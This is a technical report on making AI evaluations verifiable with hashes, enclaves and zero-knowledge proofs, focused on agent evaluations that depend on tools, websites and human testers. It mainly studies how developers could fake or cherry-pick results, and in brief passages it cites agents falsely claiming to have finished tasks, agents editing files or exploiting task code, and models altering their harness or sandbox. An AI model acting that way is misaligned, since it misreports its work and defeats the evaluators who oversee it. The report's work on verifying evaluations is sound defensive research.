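# Attesting evaluations of AI agents that depend on outside tools, websites and human testers

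## What an attested evaluation proves, and what agent evaluations add

An AI evaluation gives a model a set of tasks and scores its responses. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and customers and regulators rely on them but usually cannot check them. The weights of most commercial models (the numbers set by training that make up the model) are secret, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test on the same model. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that without such checks, a provider has a reason to advertise one model's score and serve its customers another model, because a strong model can cost more to run.

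An attested evaluation comes with evidence, either a signature from protected hardware or a cryptographic proof, that ties the score to one exact model and one exact test. Anyone can check this evidence without seeing the model. Researchers have built working versions for tests that consist of a fixed list of prompts. Evaluations of agents are harder to attest. An *agent* is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a program or opening a web page, and receives the result before choosing again. Those results come from websites, programs and sometimes people, and a signature over the model and the prompts does not cover them.

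### Hashes, enclaves and proofs

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. It is infeasible in practice to find two files with the same hash or to recover a file from its hash. Publishing a hash therefore commits the publisher to a file without revealing it, so the hash is called a *commitment*. If a company publishes the hash of its weights in March, it cannot claim in June that it had hashed different weights. If a message is short, someone could guess it and check the guess by hashing it, so the committing party first appends a long random string.

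A commitment does not show whether anyone ever used the file. One way to settle that is with an *enclave*, or trusted execution environment, which is a processor region or virtual machine that the hardware isolates from the machine's own operator. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates at start-up and destroys at shutdown, so data-centre staff cannot read its contents. Phones already use enclaves for biometric login, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing", according to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026).

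The hardware also records a *measurement*, the hash of the software loaded into the enclave. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each layer of software hashes the next before passing control to it, from the firmware up to the application. The *measured boundary* consists of the components whose code and starting state these hashes cover.

Someone far away can then ask what the enclave is running, an exchange called remote attestation. The processor returns a signed report that contains the measurement, a random number (a nonce) supplied by the person asking, and a few bytes supplied by the program in the enclave. The nonce stops the operator from reusing an old report (*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, 2026). The signing key derives from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the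 manufacturer publishes certificates that authenticate the key. If the program fills its bytes with hashes of its inputs and output, the signed report becomes an *attestation* of a computation, a statement that a measured program produced a given output from given inputs.

A measurement is useful only if the checker can tell which software it belongs to. Trask and colleagues therefore call for reproducible builds, meaning that any third party can compile the public source code and get the same hash. Even a correct measurement can mislead. In their example, the enclave's software permits remote login, so an administrator can log in and change the code after the hardware has signed the report. The checker therefore has to know the software well enough to rule out such access. The software also depends on the chip maker's closed firmware, which nobody else can rebuild. That makes the chip maker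 a *trust assumption*, a party whose honesty the checker takes for granted.

A *zero-knowledge proof* removes the need to trust the chip maker. Whoever runs a computation produces a short string that lets anyone check mathematically that the computation was correct, even when some of its inputs stay secret. South and colleagues applied this to model evaluations in 2024. Their software rewrites a model as a circuit, a long list of arithmetic constraints, with the weights as a secret input and the prompt as a public one. The proof shows that the output follows from these inputs, and it includes a hash of the weights. A set of such proofs covering a whole benchmark, all with the same hash, gives a verifiable score. A customer who later doubts which model is answering can request a proof for a particular answer and compare its hash with the one from the evaluation.

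The proofs took too much time and storage to be practical. For a version of the small language model nanoGPT with 250,000 parameters, one proof took 2,781 seconds and required a proving key of 219 gigabytes, although checking it took only 2.69 seconds. A language model needs one proof for every token (roughly, a word fragment) that it generates. Proving an answer of 100 tokens would therefore take one machine about 77 hours, though several machines can prove different tokens at the same time.

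South and colleagues also had a problem unrelated to speed with HumanEval, a benchmark that scores a model by running the programs it writes. Proving that a particular model wrote a program only requires combining the proofs for the program's tokens. Proving that the program passed while keeping it hidden is much harder, because the proof must cover the program's execution as well as the model's.

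### A fixed-prompt evaluation, step by step

Using hardware is cheaper, and *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest description of such a design. It assumes that the model provider will not share the weights, and that the auditor will share the test with a regulator but not with the provider. The procedure runs as follows.

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the audit code and the dataset.
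2. An enclave starts from a public software image and generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one secret. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement of the image and the public key.
3. The provider and the auditor each check the report, comparing the measurement with the images they accept and the signature with the vendor's key. Only then do they encrypt their files for this enclave and upload them: the weights from the provider, the code and prompts from the auditor.
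4. The enclave decrypts the files and runs the audit code against the model in a sandbox, a walled-off area within the enclave. Either side may have supplied malicious code, and the sandbox keeps it away from the measurements and the signing step.
5. The audit code returns a single aggregate result. The enclave hashes the model, the code and the data, and obtains a signature that binds those hashes to the result.
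6. The enclave publishes the result and the attestation in a transparency log, a public record that makes later tampering visible, and shuts down.

The main purpose of the attestation is the binding in step 5, which ties the result to the model and the audit. Implementers should not copy this step from the paper's pseudocode, which passes the hashes of the model and the audit to the signing function but omits the result. The paper's text makes clear that the signature is meant to cover the result too. The enclave publishes the result alongside the signature, so if the signature didn't cover it, anyone could put a different number beside a genuine signature.

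Another protocol extends the guarantee to customers. A second enclave loads the model, stops if its hash differs from the audited model's, and signs each answer together with the prompt and the audit score. The provider can also have an enclave compress the model before the audit and attest that the compressed version came from the original. This attestation doesn't show that the compressed model's score holds for the original, which has to be tested empirically.

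Schnabl and colleagues ran their prototype in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model with eight billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They took 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries of articles) and ToxicChat (user messages, a few of them attempts to break the model's safeguards). They ran the same tests on ordinary processors and on a graphics processor (GPU), where the model kept its 16-bit precision.

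| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary CPU, 4 cores | Ordinary CPU, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The paper's headline cost, 21.7 times that of GPU inference, compares the GPU with an ordinary CPU without the enclave ($0.12 against $2.61). The enclave run cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU run and was about 110 times slower. Most of the difference comes from running inference on a CPU; the enclave roughly doubles the CPU price because it needs a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on GPUs with enclave support to reduce the overhead to about five times. The prototype's prices are tolerable for 1,500 short answers, but a single long agent task can use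 100,000 tokens, which takes 15 hours at 1.84 tokens a second.

On Nitro, everyone must trust Amazon as both the chip vendor and the cloud operator. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' hardware, so that each reader can choose which signature to trust. This makes it harder to keep the weights and the test secret, since breaking any one of the enclaves would leak both. Schnabl and colleagues cite published attacks that have broken enclaves using side channels, malicious interrupts and memory aliasing.

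If the hardware has not been compromised, the attestation establishes that this code ran this model on this data and returned this number. A second run may well return another number. The three CPU columns above come from the same compressed model, and its MMLU accuracy ranges from 48.6 to 52.6%. With 500 questions, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so this spread is unsurprising, but a provider allowed to choose among several attested runs can report the best one. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) states that a signature links one outcome to one state of the platform, and does not show that the model could have produced no other output from that input. Showing that would require measuring the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator. Even then, the output is reproducible only on a fixed numerical pipeline, because parallel hardware can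 add the same numbers in a different order and get a slightly different sum.

### The double-blind evaluations

The auditor wants to hide the test because prompts a developer has seen can end up in training data, by accident or otherwise, and later scores then partly measure memorization. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and co-authors that found strong evidence of such leakage for roughly half of 31 models. An evaluator who tests a closed model through the developer's ordinary interface gives the developer the prompts in plain text.

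OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, first tried enclaves as a way around this in 2024, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. It used GPT-2, an old open model, in place of an Anthropic model, and five rows of the public biology dataset CAMEL-bio in place of a confidential test. The enclave combined an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU on Microsoft's cloud. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving files and computing took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest preparing, reading and approving code. In March 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined on confidential evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*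 (2026).

The first test with real secrets on both sides followed in 2026. Google DeepMind announced it on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the partners call "frontier class", although it is a small model from the 2025 generation. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark of the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and they covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with its own private prompts, written to draw out content harmful in Singapore's context. Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses, and the evaluators could not see the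 weights, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

The machine was a Google Cloud server with Intel's enclave technology (TDX) and one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, citing NVIDIA's description of the H100. If that figure holds in practice, the cost problem of *Attestable Audits* is largely solved for models that fit on a single GPU. Larger models need clusters of enclaves, which the partners have not yet tried.

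Each side also had code it did not want to show. The scheme lets a party redact parts of its program if software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data over a network. The pilot did not fully achieve this, because Google's inference code relied on proprietary components that the team judged too laborious to replace. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect everything. Google publishes reference values for the operating system image, but outsiders cannot reproduce the individual builds because they take private signing keys as inputs. Google also ran the machines, and its own service signed and verified the attestation reports, even though the prompts were meant to stay hidden from Google.

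AVERI's staff decrypted the outputs and judged them. The enclave's attestation can show how those outputs were produced, but readers would have to trust AVERI for any score based on them. *Double Blind Evals* doesn't report a score or the number of prompts.

Trask and colleagues also report no tests with tools or with more than one turn of conversation. The closest they come is to speculate about future evaluations of cyber capabilities. They suggest that if a model tried to alter its harness, weights or sandbox, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the instance would halt. This fits poorly with their account of measurement, in which the hardware hashes each layer as it loads. A later change in memory would leave the recorded hash as it was, as in their example of the administrator who logs in. The instance would halt only if another program in the enclave kept re-measuring the others.

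### The parts of an agent evaluation

All of these evaluations give the model a prompt, collect an answer and move on to the next. Everything the model will read exists before the test begins, so the auditor can hash it. In an agent evaluation, most of what the model will read does not exist until the test is under way, so the auditor cannot hash it in advance.

When an agent is asked to book a flight, a program called the *harness* sends the model its instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with an action, such as a search for flights on a certain date. The harness runs the search and returns the result as an *observation*, which the model uses to choose its next action. The *environment* is everything that responds to the model's actions, which may include files, programs, websites, services, simulated users or people. The harness keeps the *transcript*, the ordered record of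 prompts, outputs, actions and observations. A *grader*, which may be a set of tests, a program, another model or a person, scores the finished run.

The grader often has to look beyond the transcript. In its guide to agent evaluations, Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent can write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

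The table sets each part against the scheme of *Attestable Audits*.

| Part | With fixed prompts | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Covered by the hash of the weights | Covered in the same way |
| Harness | A short loop within the audit code, covered | A larger program, covered if it runs in the enclave |
| Tools | None | Code in the enclave is covered; a remote service behind it is not |
| Environment | None | Uncovered, unless the evaluator can load all of it into the enclave |
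| Grader | A program or classifier in the audit code, covered | Covered only if both the grader and the state it reads are in the enclave |
| Human tester | None | Uncovered |

An attested score can be worthless if the attestation doesn't cover the agent's environment. Suppose a developer runs a web research test inside an enclave with the right weights, harness and questions, but the harness sends its searches to an index that the developer operates. The developer can make the index return a page containing the answer. The model copies the answer, the grader marks it correct, and the hardware signs the hashes and the score. Every item in the signed statement is true, but a checker who verifies it learns nothing about how well the model does research. Live websites also change from week to week, so even two honest runs with identical hashes can pose different tests.

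Tool use also conflicts with the secrecy of the double-blind design, which keeps the prompts private by preventing hidden code from reaching a network. An agent that searches the web needs network access, and its queries will often repeat parts of the task. An evaluator who wants to test browsing has to accept that some of the questions may leak, restrict the browsing, or put a copy of the web inside the isolated environment.

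Grading is less reliable for agents than for multiple-choice questions, even when no one cheats. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) examined five agent configurations on 108 tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. With every model, they found passing runs in which no traceable computation led to the answer, and runs in which the agent falsely claimed to have finished. An attestation would still have certified those passes, because the grader did award the credit. South and colleagues had already acknowledged this limit in their own proofs, which are "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

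Repetition also matters more for agent evaluations. Sediqin and colleagues found that, depending on the model, 18 to 46% of the tasks they studied did not stay within one score band over five runs. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, they judged only 42.2% of 180 recorded passes trustworthy under their rules, and rejected the others mainly for instability. An attested score from one agent run is therefore a much less reliable guide to the model's ability than an attested MMLU score, and a developer gains more by discarding bad runs.

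Human testers are the hardest case. In red-teaming, where people try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, the tester writes each message after reading the model's last reply, so there is no list of prompts to hash beforehand. The harness can hash the finished conversation so that later changes to it can be detected, but the hash doesn't prove who the tester was or whether that person was really trying.

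## What can be proved about a run that depends on outside answers

A proof or attestation of an agent run shows that, given these observations, this model took these actions and this grader gave this score. Hashes identify the model, the harness and the grader, and the evidence covers every computation they performed. The observations are inputs to that computation, so the evidence establishes what they were, but it cannot by itself show that they came from the website or program that was supposed to supply them.

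### An invented observation

Suppose an evaluator asks an agent what year a small town's library got its new roof. The answer, 1987, is somewhere in the scanned council minutes on the town's website. The developer runs the evaluation on its own machines and proves each computation.

1. The model reads the question and replies with an action, a search of the town's website for "library roof". A proof shows that the model with the published hash produced this action from this question.
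2. The developer's machine never contacts the website. An employee, or a stronger model, sees the query, looks up the answer and writes a short page stating that the library got its new roof in 1987. The harness passes this page to the model as the search result, and the model answers "1987". A second proof shows that the same model produced this answer from the question, its own action and the page. A third shows that the grader compared the answer with the key and awarded a point.

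All three proofs verify because every computation happened as stated. In an honest run, the website would have returned forty pages of badly scanned minutes. The model might then have misread them, answered "1978" and scored zero, and the three proofs for that run would have been equally valid.

The conditional claim is still useful because it rules out the developer swapping in another model, editing the answer or changing the score afterwards. If the developer also has to publish the transcript, inventing pages is risky because anyone can compare the pages recorded in it with the website. That comparison is impossible if the transcript stays secret, and it proves little if the website has changed since.

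Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, describes a trading agent that proves a client's order is below a limit without revealing the amount. The proof covers only the number the agent committed to, which could be one that appears nowhere in the order database. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap. The preferred remedy is to run the proving software beside the database and have the database sign the commitment. A second remedy uses an enclave to attest which program read the value, but Gopalakrishna tested it only against a mock attestation authority.

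### A formal model of an authentic run

Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, define what it would take to close the gap. VET stands for "verifiable execution traces". They had in mind agents that trade or manage money on a machine belonging to someone else, the *host*. Users of such an agent want to know that a decision came from the agent and that the host did not make it up. The definitions carry over to evaluations, with the developer as host:

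- A *tool* is a function that takes a string and returns a string.
- The *core* is the language model. It takes the transcript so far and returns some text and a set of tool calls.
- An *agent* is a core together with a set of authorised tools.
- An *execution trace* lists the steps of a run. Each step contains the core's text and the tool calls, with their inputs and results.
- A *valid trace* is one that this agent can produce. The core must have produced each output from the transcript so far, and each recorded result must be what the tool returns for that input.

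A message is authentic if the agent produced it, as text or as the input to a tool, in a run with a valid trace. The host turns a message and its trace into a proof, which a verifier accepts or rejects. The scheme is *complete* if the verifier always accepts an honest proof of an authentic message. It is *sound* if no adversary with realistic computing power can make the verifier accept an inauthentic message, except with negligible probability.

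By these definitions, the trace in the library example is invalid because the town's website does not return that page for that query. Soundness therefore requires evidence for the tool results as well as for the model's outputs. Each agent has an identity document that lists its components and gives a way to verify each one, such as the public key of a particular notary. The agent's ID is the hash of this document.

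Treating a tool as a function is awkward for live websites, because a function always returns the same result for the same input and a news site does not. A valid result from a live site can only mean that the site returned this page for this query at some time, so a page from last month is as valid as today's.

### How trust assumptions accumulate

A proof of a whole run is a bundle of proofs, one for each model call and each tool call, and they can be of different kinds. The verifier checks each proof and then checks that the transcript is consistent, so that the page recorded as a search result is the same page the model read next. Grigor and colleagues prove a composition theorem about such bundles. If each component's proof is complete and sound against some class of adversaries, the bundle is complete, and it is sound against

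Adv(agent) = Adv(core) ∩ Adv(tool 1) ∩ … ∩ Adv(tool n).

The intersection contains only the adversaries that every component withstands, so the theorem gives no guarantee against someone who can forge even one kind of proof in the bundle. The theorem holds because, if the verifier accepts an inauthentic message and the transcript is consistent, at least one of the component proofs must be a forgery.

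The cryptographic risk stays tiny even in a long run. If an adversary can forge any one proof with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the risk over 1,000 proofs is at most about 2⁻⁹⁰. The need to trust people and companies grows much faster. Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent that fetches prices from CoinGecko and sentiment data from Polymarket through an enclave proxy, which relays each request and signs what it sent and received. Claude Haiku 4.5 makes the agent's decisions through Anthropic's interface, and a notary takes part in the encrypted connection and certifies the exchange. Anyone relying on a trade has to trust the enclave's manufacturer, the notary, CoinGecko, Polymarket and Anthropic.

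Suppose each of these five fails independently with probability 2 percent (a figure chosen only for illustration). All five hold with probability 0.98⁵, or 90.4 percent, so the chain fails with probability 9.6 percent. With ten parties, it fails with probability 18.3 percent. If the failures are correlated, the risk for five parties is between 2 and 10 percent. Requiring two independent notaries to certify the same exchange would cut the risk from that link to 0.04 percent and the total to 7.8 percent. Redundancy reduces the risk only from the link that has it, and each outside service adds another link.

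### When the developer owns the tool

The theorem assumes that each outside service behaves as its interface specifies. Grigor and colleagues state this assumption openly and exclude services that are faulty or collude with the host. The assumption seems reasonable for a trading agent, since CoinGecko has little to gain from deceiving one trader.

In an evaluation, the premise can fail. If the developer runs the search index, the same company owns both the host and the tool, and it wants a high score. In the library example, a notary would then truthfully certify that the developer's server returned the invented page. If the identity document defines the tool as "whatever this server returns", the trace is even valid, and every part of the scheme has worked as designed.

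An evaluator therefore has to ask who operates each service and what they stand to gain from the score. A service run by a party with no stake in the score fits the premise better. Alternatively, the tool's code can run inside the measured boundary, so the attestation covers how the tool behaves. Neither option is available for every tool.

A service can also make the premise false without anyone cheating. According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), the benchmark MedAgentBench grades a change to a medical record from the request the agent sent and never reads the record back. If the tool accepted the request and lost the data, the agent would still get credit, and an attestation would certify that credit.

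Some work on protecting benchmarks, such as *BenchShield* (2026), trusts the evaluation host and treats the agent as the adversary, because an agent can edit files or exploit mistakes in the task's code. When a developer evaluates its own agent, the evidence has to hold up against both the host and the agent.

### What theory rules out

In complexity theory, an *oracle* is a source that a computation can query but not inspect, such as a random function, a database, the web or a human expert. Several theorems deal with proving computations that use oracles.

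When a computation uses no oracle, a verifier can check *t* steps in time that grows roughly with the logarithm of *t*, because each step follows from the previous one by fixed rules that the proof can encode. An oracle's answer does not follow from anything else in the computation. *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds* (Chiesa and Liu, 2020) covers probabilistically checkable proofs, which a verifier checks by reading a few places in a long proof. It shows that when the oracle is a random function, there are *t*-step computations for which no such proof can be checked in substantially fewer than *t* steps. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) extends the result to proofs that only need to resist cheaters with limited computing power, and to protocols in which the two sides exchange several messages. In these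 cases too, the verifier cannot in general use far fewer than *t* queries.

These results rely on the fact that when two oracles differ in a single random place, a verifier that makes few queries will almost certainly miss the difference, yet the outcome may depend on it. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this, in which a cheating prover runs the computation correctly but against an oracle with one changed answer. The invented library page is an attack of this kind.

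The theorems matter less for agent evaluations than they may seem to. They rule out shortcuts, but the verifier can still repeat every query. Doing so would save little in the computations used for the proofs, where queries make up most of the work. But an agent performs billions of arithmetic operations for every page it reads, so an auditor who repeated all of its searches would do far less work than the model did.

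The greater difficulty is that the theorems assume the prover and verifier can query the same unchanging oracle, which is often untrue in real evaluations. A website may have changed by the time the auditor queries it, or may give the auditor a different answer than it gave the agent. However, Chiesa and Liu observe that if a verifier could learn the whole oracle, ordinary proof techniques might apply again, with each query replaced by a computation. An evaluator can do something similar by copying a fixed set of web pages into the test.

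### Spot checks and signatures

Researchers have found two main ways around the impossibility. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider only *robust* computations, whose output stays the same if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. A cheater must then falsify more than that fraction to change the output, and on the order of 1/ε random checks have a good chance of catching a false answer.

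A single agent task is rarely robust, since one page can settle the library question. The score on a large benchmark is more robust, because a developer would have to fake at least 50 of 1,000 tasks to raise it by five percentage points. If an auditor picks 90 of those tasks at random and repeats every query in them, the chance of missing all 50 fakes is below 1 percent. The auditor has to check whole tasks, because a fake task may contain only one false observation. Suppose each task involves 20 observations and the developer invented one in each of the 50 fakes. Only 0.25 percent of all observations would then be false, and a random sample of 90 individual observations would miss all of them about 80 percent of the time. The method also works only if the sources still give the same answers.

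The developer must not be able to predict which answers the verifier will sample. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that a fixed public checking rule with short parameters and few queries cannot work for robust computations in general. Their example is a computation that takes the majority of many yes-or-no answers. A prover who can work out which answers will be checked can leave those correct and falsify the rest. In their own construction, the verifier has a secret key that hides which answers it will check.

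The other solution is for the source to sign each query together with its answer. The prover can then include the signature checks in the computation being proved. The verifier needs no queries, the computation need not be robust, and anyone can check the proof. Goldwasser and Kalai show this for short proofs that the prover can update after every step. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, independently show it for proofs that keep the inputs secret. The signer can be a physician, a laboratory or trusted hardware that runs a database. Everyone must trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to protect the key. The problem of ownership therefore returns, because a developer who runs the tool server also holds its signing key.

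Chiesa and colleagues also prove that without signatures, some computations that query an oracle cannot be verified without exposing the secret input, no matter how long the verifier works. In their example, the secret is the structure of a drug molecule, which a partner has to submit to repeat a laboratory test. Private test questions raise a similar problem, because an auditor who repeats an agent's searches sends parts of the questions to the search service again. Signed answers would let the auditor verify the run without seeing the questions.

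### Proofs that travel with the data

An agent run is a chain of computations with new inputs arriving between them. *Proof-Carrying Data and Hearsay Arguments from Signature Cards* (Chiesa and Tromer, 2010) gives a general method for proving such chains correct. In its example, Alice runs a long computation, *y* = *F*(*x*), and publishes *y* with a proof. Bob later computes *z* = *G*(*y*) and uses Alice's proof to build his own proof that *z* = *G*(*F*(*x*)), without repeating her work. The length of Bob's proof hardly depends on how long Alice's computation took.

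In the general version, every message carries a short proof that it and its entire history satisfy a rule called the compliance predicate. Inputs, including those from people, may arrive while the computation is running, which suits an agent's loop. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) sketches a similar design for agents, in which one proof per turn covers the record of the web exchange, the agent's computation and the previous turn's proof.

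For an evaluation, the rule could require that the committed model produced each action and that each observation carries a signature from a listed source. The rule can check the signature on a page but not whether the page is true. Alice's proof has the same limit, because it shows that *y* = *F*(*x*) for the *x* she chose, whether or not that *x* is accurate.

Chiesa and Tromer also rely on trusted hardware. Every party receives a signature card or similar token, which adds fresh random bits to each input and signs the two together. The signature shows only that someone submitted the input, and even that requires trusting the card's manufacturer. For agent evaluations, the method can keep the evidence short and the steps in order, but the claim it proves still depends on the observations.

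### Order and freshness

Hashes and signatures can be strong or worthless evidence, depending on when the parties made them. A developer that sees the tasks before committing to a model can train the model on those tasks and then commit to the result. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a certification workflow in which the provider receives the audit data before committing to a model. The developer should instead publish the hash of the weights before it learns anything about the tasks.

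The evaluator must also commit to the tasks in advance, or it could change them after seeing who has entered. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes sealing the tasks in an encrypted archive, publishing the archive's hash, and freezing all submissions before the test. For agents, the commitments should also cover the harness, the grader, the list of permitted sources and the starting state of the environment. Otherwise, a developer who controls the environment could plant answers in it after learning the tasks.

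Commitments do not prevent repeated attempts. *LLM Olympiad* notes that teams can try many variants privately and submit only the best. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) limits this by having a central server schedule the queries and run each live test once per model.

When evaluating an agent, the host can also retry in the middle of a run. It delivers a search result, watches the model's next action, and if the action is bad, restores the earlier state and tries again. If each attempt independently has a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 76 percent. The transcript the host keeps is consistent, and all its proofs verify. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not stop a host from choosing which outputs to reveal. A hash-chained log can expose abandoned attempts if someone outside the company receives each entry before the next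 step begins.

Evidence can also be out of date. Grigor and colleagues state that their scheme does not guarantee freshness, so a host could collect genuine, certified web exchanges over several months and use whichever one helps. The usual defence is a nonce. In Gopalakrishna's system, a gateway issues a new nonce for each request, and the proof covers the nonce, the action and the identities of both agents, so nobody can prepare the proof in advance.

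A nonce shows when someone produced the evidence, but the content can be much older. *RFC 9334*, a remote attestation architecture from the internet standards body IETF, makes this point about attested values in general. Suppose an auditor sends a nonce and two seconds later receives a signed report containing a web page that the enclave fetched thirty days earlier. The nonce is correct and the report is new. To decide whether the page is recent enough, the auditor has to add its age at signing to those two seconds and compare the total with a limit. Only the enclave can supply the page's age at signing, so the auditor also has to trust the enclave's clock. For databases that keep numbered versions, Goldwasser and Kalai suggest putting the version number in the query, so that the source signs the version along with the answer.

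## Proving the steps of the model and the harness

A developer can back up its account of what the model and the harness did with a zero-knowledge proof, an attestation from an enclave, or an auditor's replay of the recorded run. The fastest current proofs of large models take roughly 40 to 95 times as much computation as the run itself. An enclave can add as little as a few percent, but everyone has to trust its manufacturer. Replay also takes little computation, but the auditor needs the model's weights.

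### Why the claim has to name the harness

Suppose a developer runs the same model twice on a set of interactive puzzles. The model scores 95 percent with a harness adapted to it and 70 percent with the standard harness. An attestation that identified only the weights and the tasks would be consistent with either score, so a reader could not tell which to compare with another company's result.

A harness can change a score because it sets the system prompt and the list of tools, controls how much of the history the model sees, shortens long observations, and limits how often the model may try again. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists a truncated context, a cheaper system prompt and a smaller reasoning budget among the ways a provider can quietly spend less on serving its customers. During an evaluation, the developer has the opposite incentive and may give the model more help than any customer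 will get. The signed statement therefore needs a hash of the harness and of all its settings.

The harness is an ordinary program, so checking it is easier and takes less computation than checking the model. If the transcript also records the clock readings and random numbers that the harness used, anyone with the code can run it on the recorded outputs and observations and see whether it builds the same prompts. This needs no special hardware. If the transcript has to stay secret, the harness can run in an enclave, or the developer can prove its execution with a zkVM, a system that produces zero-knowledge proofs for ordinary programs.

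### Proving a transcript in one pass

South and colleagues proved one token at a time, so each new token required proving another pass over the text before it. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) instead proves the whole transcript at once, after the run ends.

Their method relies on a property of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A component called the causal mask stops each position in a text from drawing on later positions. What the model computes at token 40 depends only on tokens 1 to 40, however long the text goes on. A single pass over the finished transcript therefore reproduces what the model computed at every step of the run. Applied to the question about the library roof, the method works like this:

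1. The prover lays out the run as one sequence: the question, the search for "library roof", the page that came back, and the answer "1987".
2. It runs the model over this sequence once and proves that pass.
3. For each token that the model supposedly wrote, the proof shows that the decoding rule picks exactly this token from the model's output at the position before it.
4. The page needs no such check, since the model did not write it. The prover attaches a separate proof for it. For a web page, this is a proof about a notarised connection to the site. For a tool that is a program, it is a zkVM proof that the program ran and returned this result.

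The result is one proof for the whole run. It also covers two steps that earlier systems left out, converting words into numbers at the start of the model's computation and choosing a token at the end.

The prover needed 0.40 seconds per token for a 512-token transcript from the old model GPT-2, or about three and a half minutes in total. This was 767 times faster than the earlier system zkGPT, and checking the proof took 0.42 seconds. A later version of the paper reports 0.30 seconds per token, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). Wang and colleagues also proved a real run of a coding assistant in 99.74 seconds. At the GPT-2 rate, that would cover about 250 tokens, so the run was presumably short.

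The saving depends on the harness only adding to the transcript. Once the transcript no longer fits in the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once, many harnesses delete old observations or have the model summarise them. Each cut starts a new sequence, so the prover has to process the remaining text again. It also has to prove that the harness followed its own rules when making the cut, because a developer who could choose what to remove could steer the run.

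### What a long run costs to prove

Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, and each entry in the result is a long sum of products. Xia and colleagues explain how a prover can convince a verifier that such a sum is right without the verifier adding it up. Their explanation uses a method called sumcheck, which checks a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* short rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random number, the prover replies with a small polynomial, and the number of remaining terms halves. A sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds, and a prover with a false total will almost certainly fail in one of them. For functions in the model that are awkward to express as sums and products, the prover shows that every input-output pair it used appears in a fixed table.

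This leaves the verifier with little to do, but the prover must account for every intermediate number in the model's computation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the total at about 600 billion for a model with 32 billion parameters and a text of 16,384 tokens. The prover also has to calculate with whole numbers modulo a prime, whereas AI chips are designed for low-precision floating-point arithmetic.

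*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reached proving rates of 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3. Both models are tiny by current standards, with 124 million and 270 million parameters. At 86 tokens per minute, a run of one million tokens would take about eight days. Spreading the work over several machines raised the rate to 1,855 tokens per minute, which would cut the time to about nine hours, but the paper's abstract does not attribute this rate to either model.

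GPU-based provers have since handled models of useful size. Solberg's system, Sable, proved 4,096 tokens of the open model Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of 6.4 cents. In the same month, November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that this model produced a given response. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the code is open source and the overhead is 70 to 95 times. In a test Solberg describes, FlashProve processed windows of 1,024 tokens at about 111 tokens per second on one H100. The test used Llama 4 Maverick, which has 401 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for each token.

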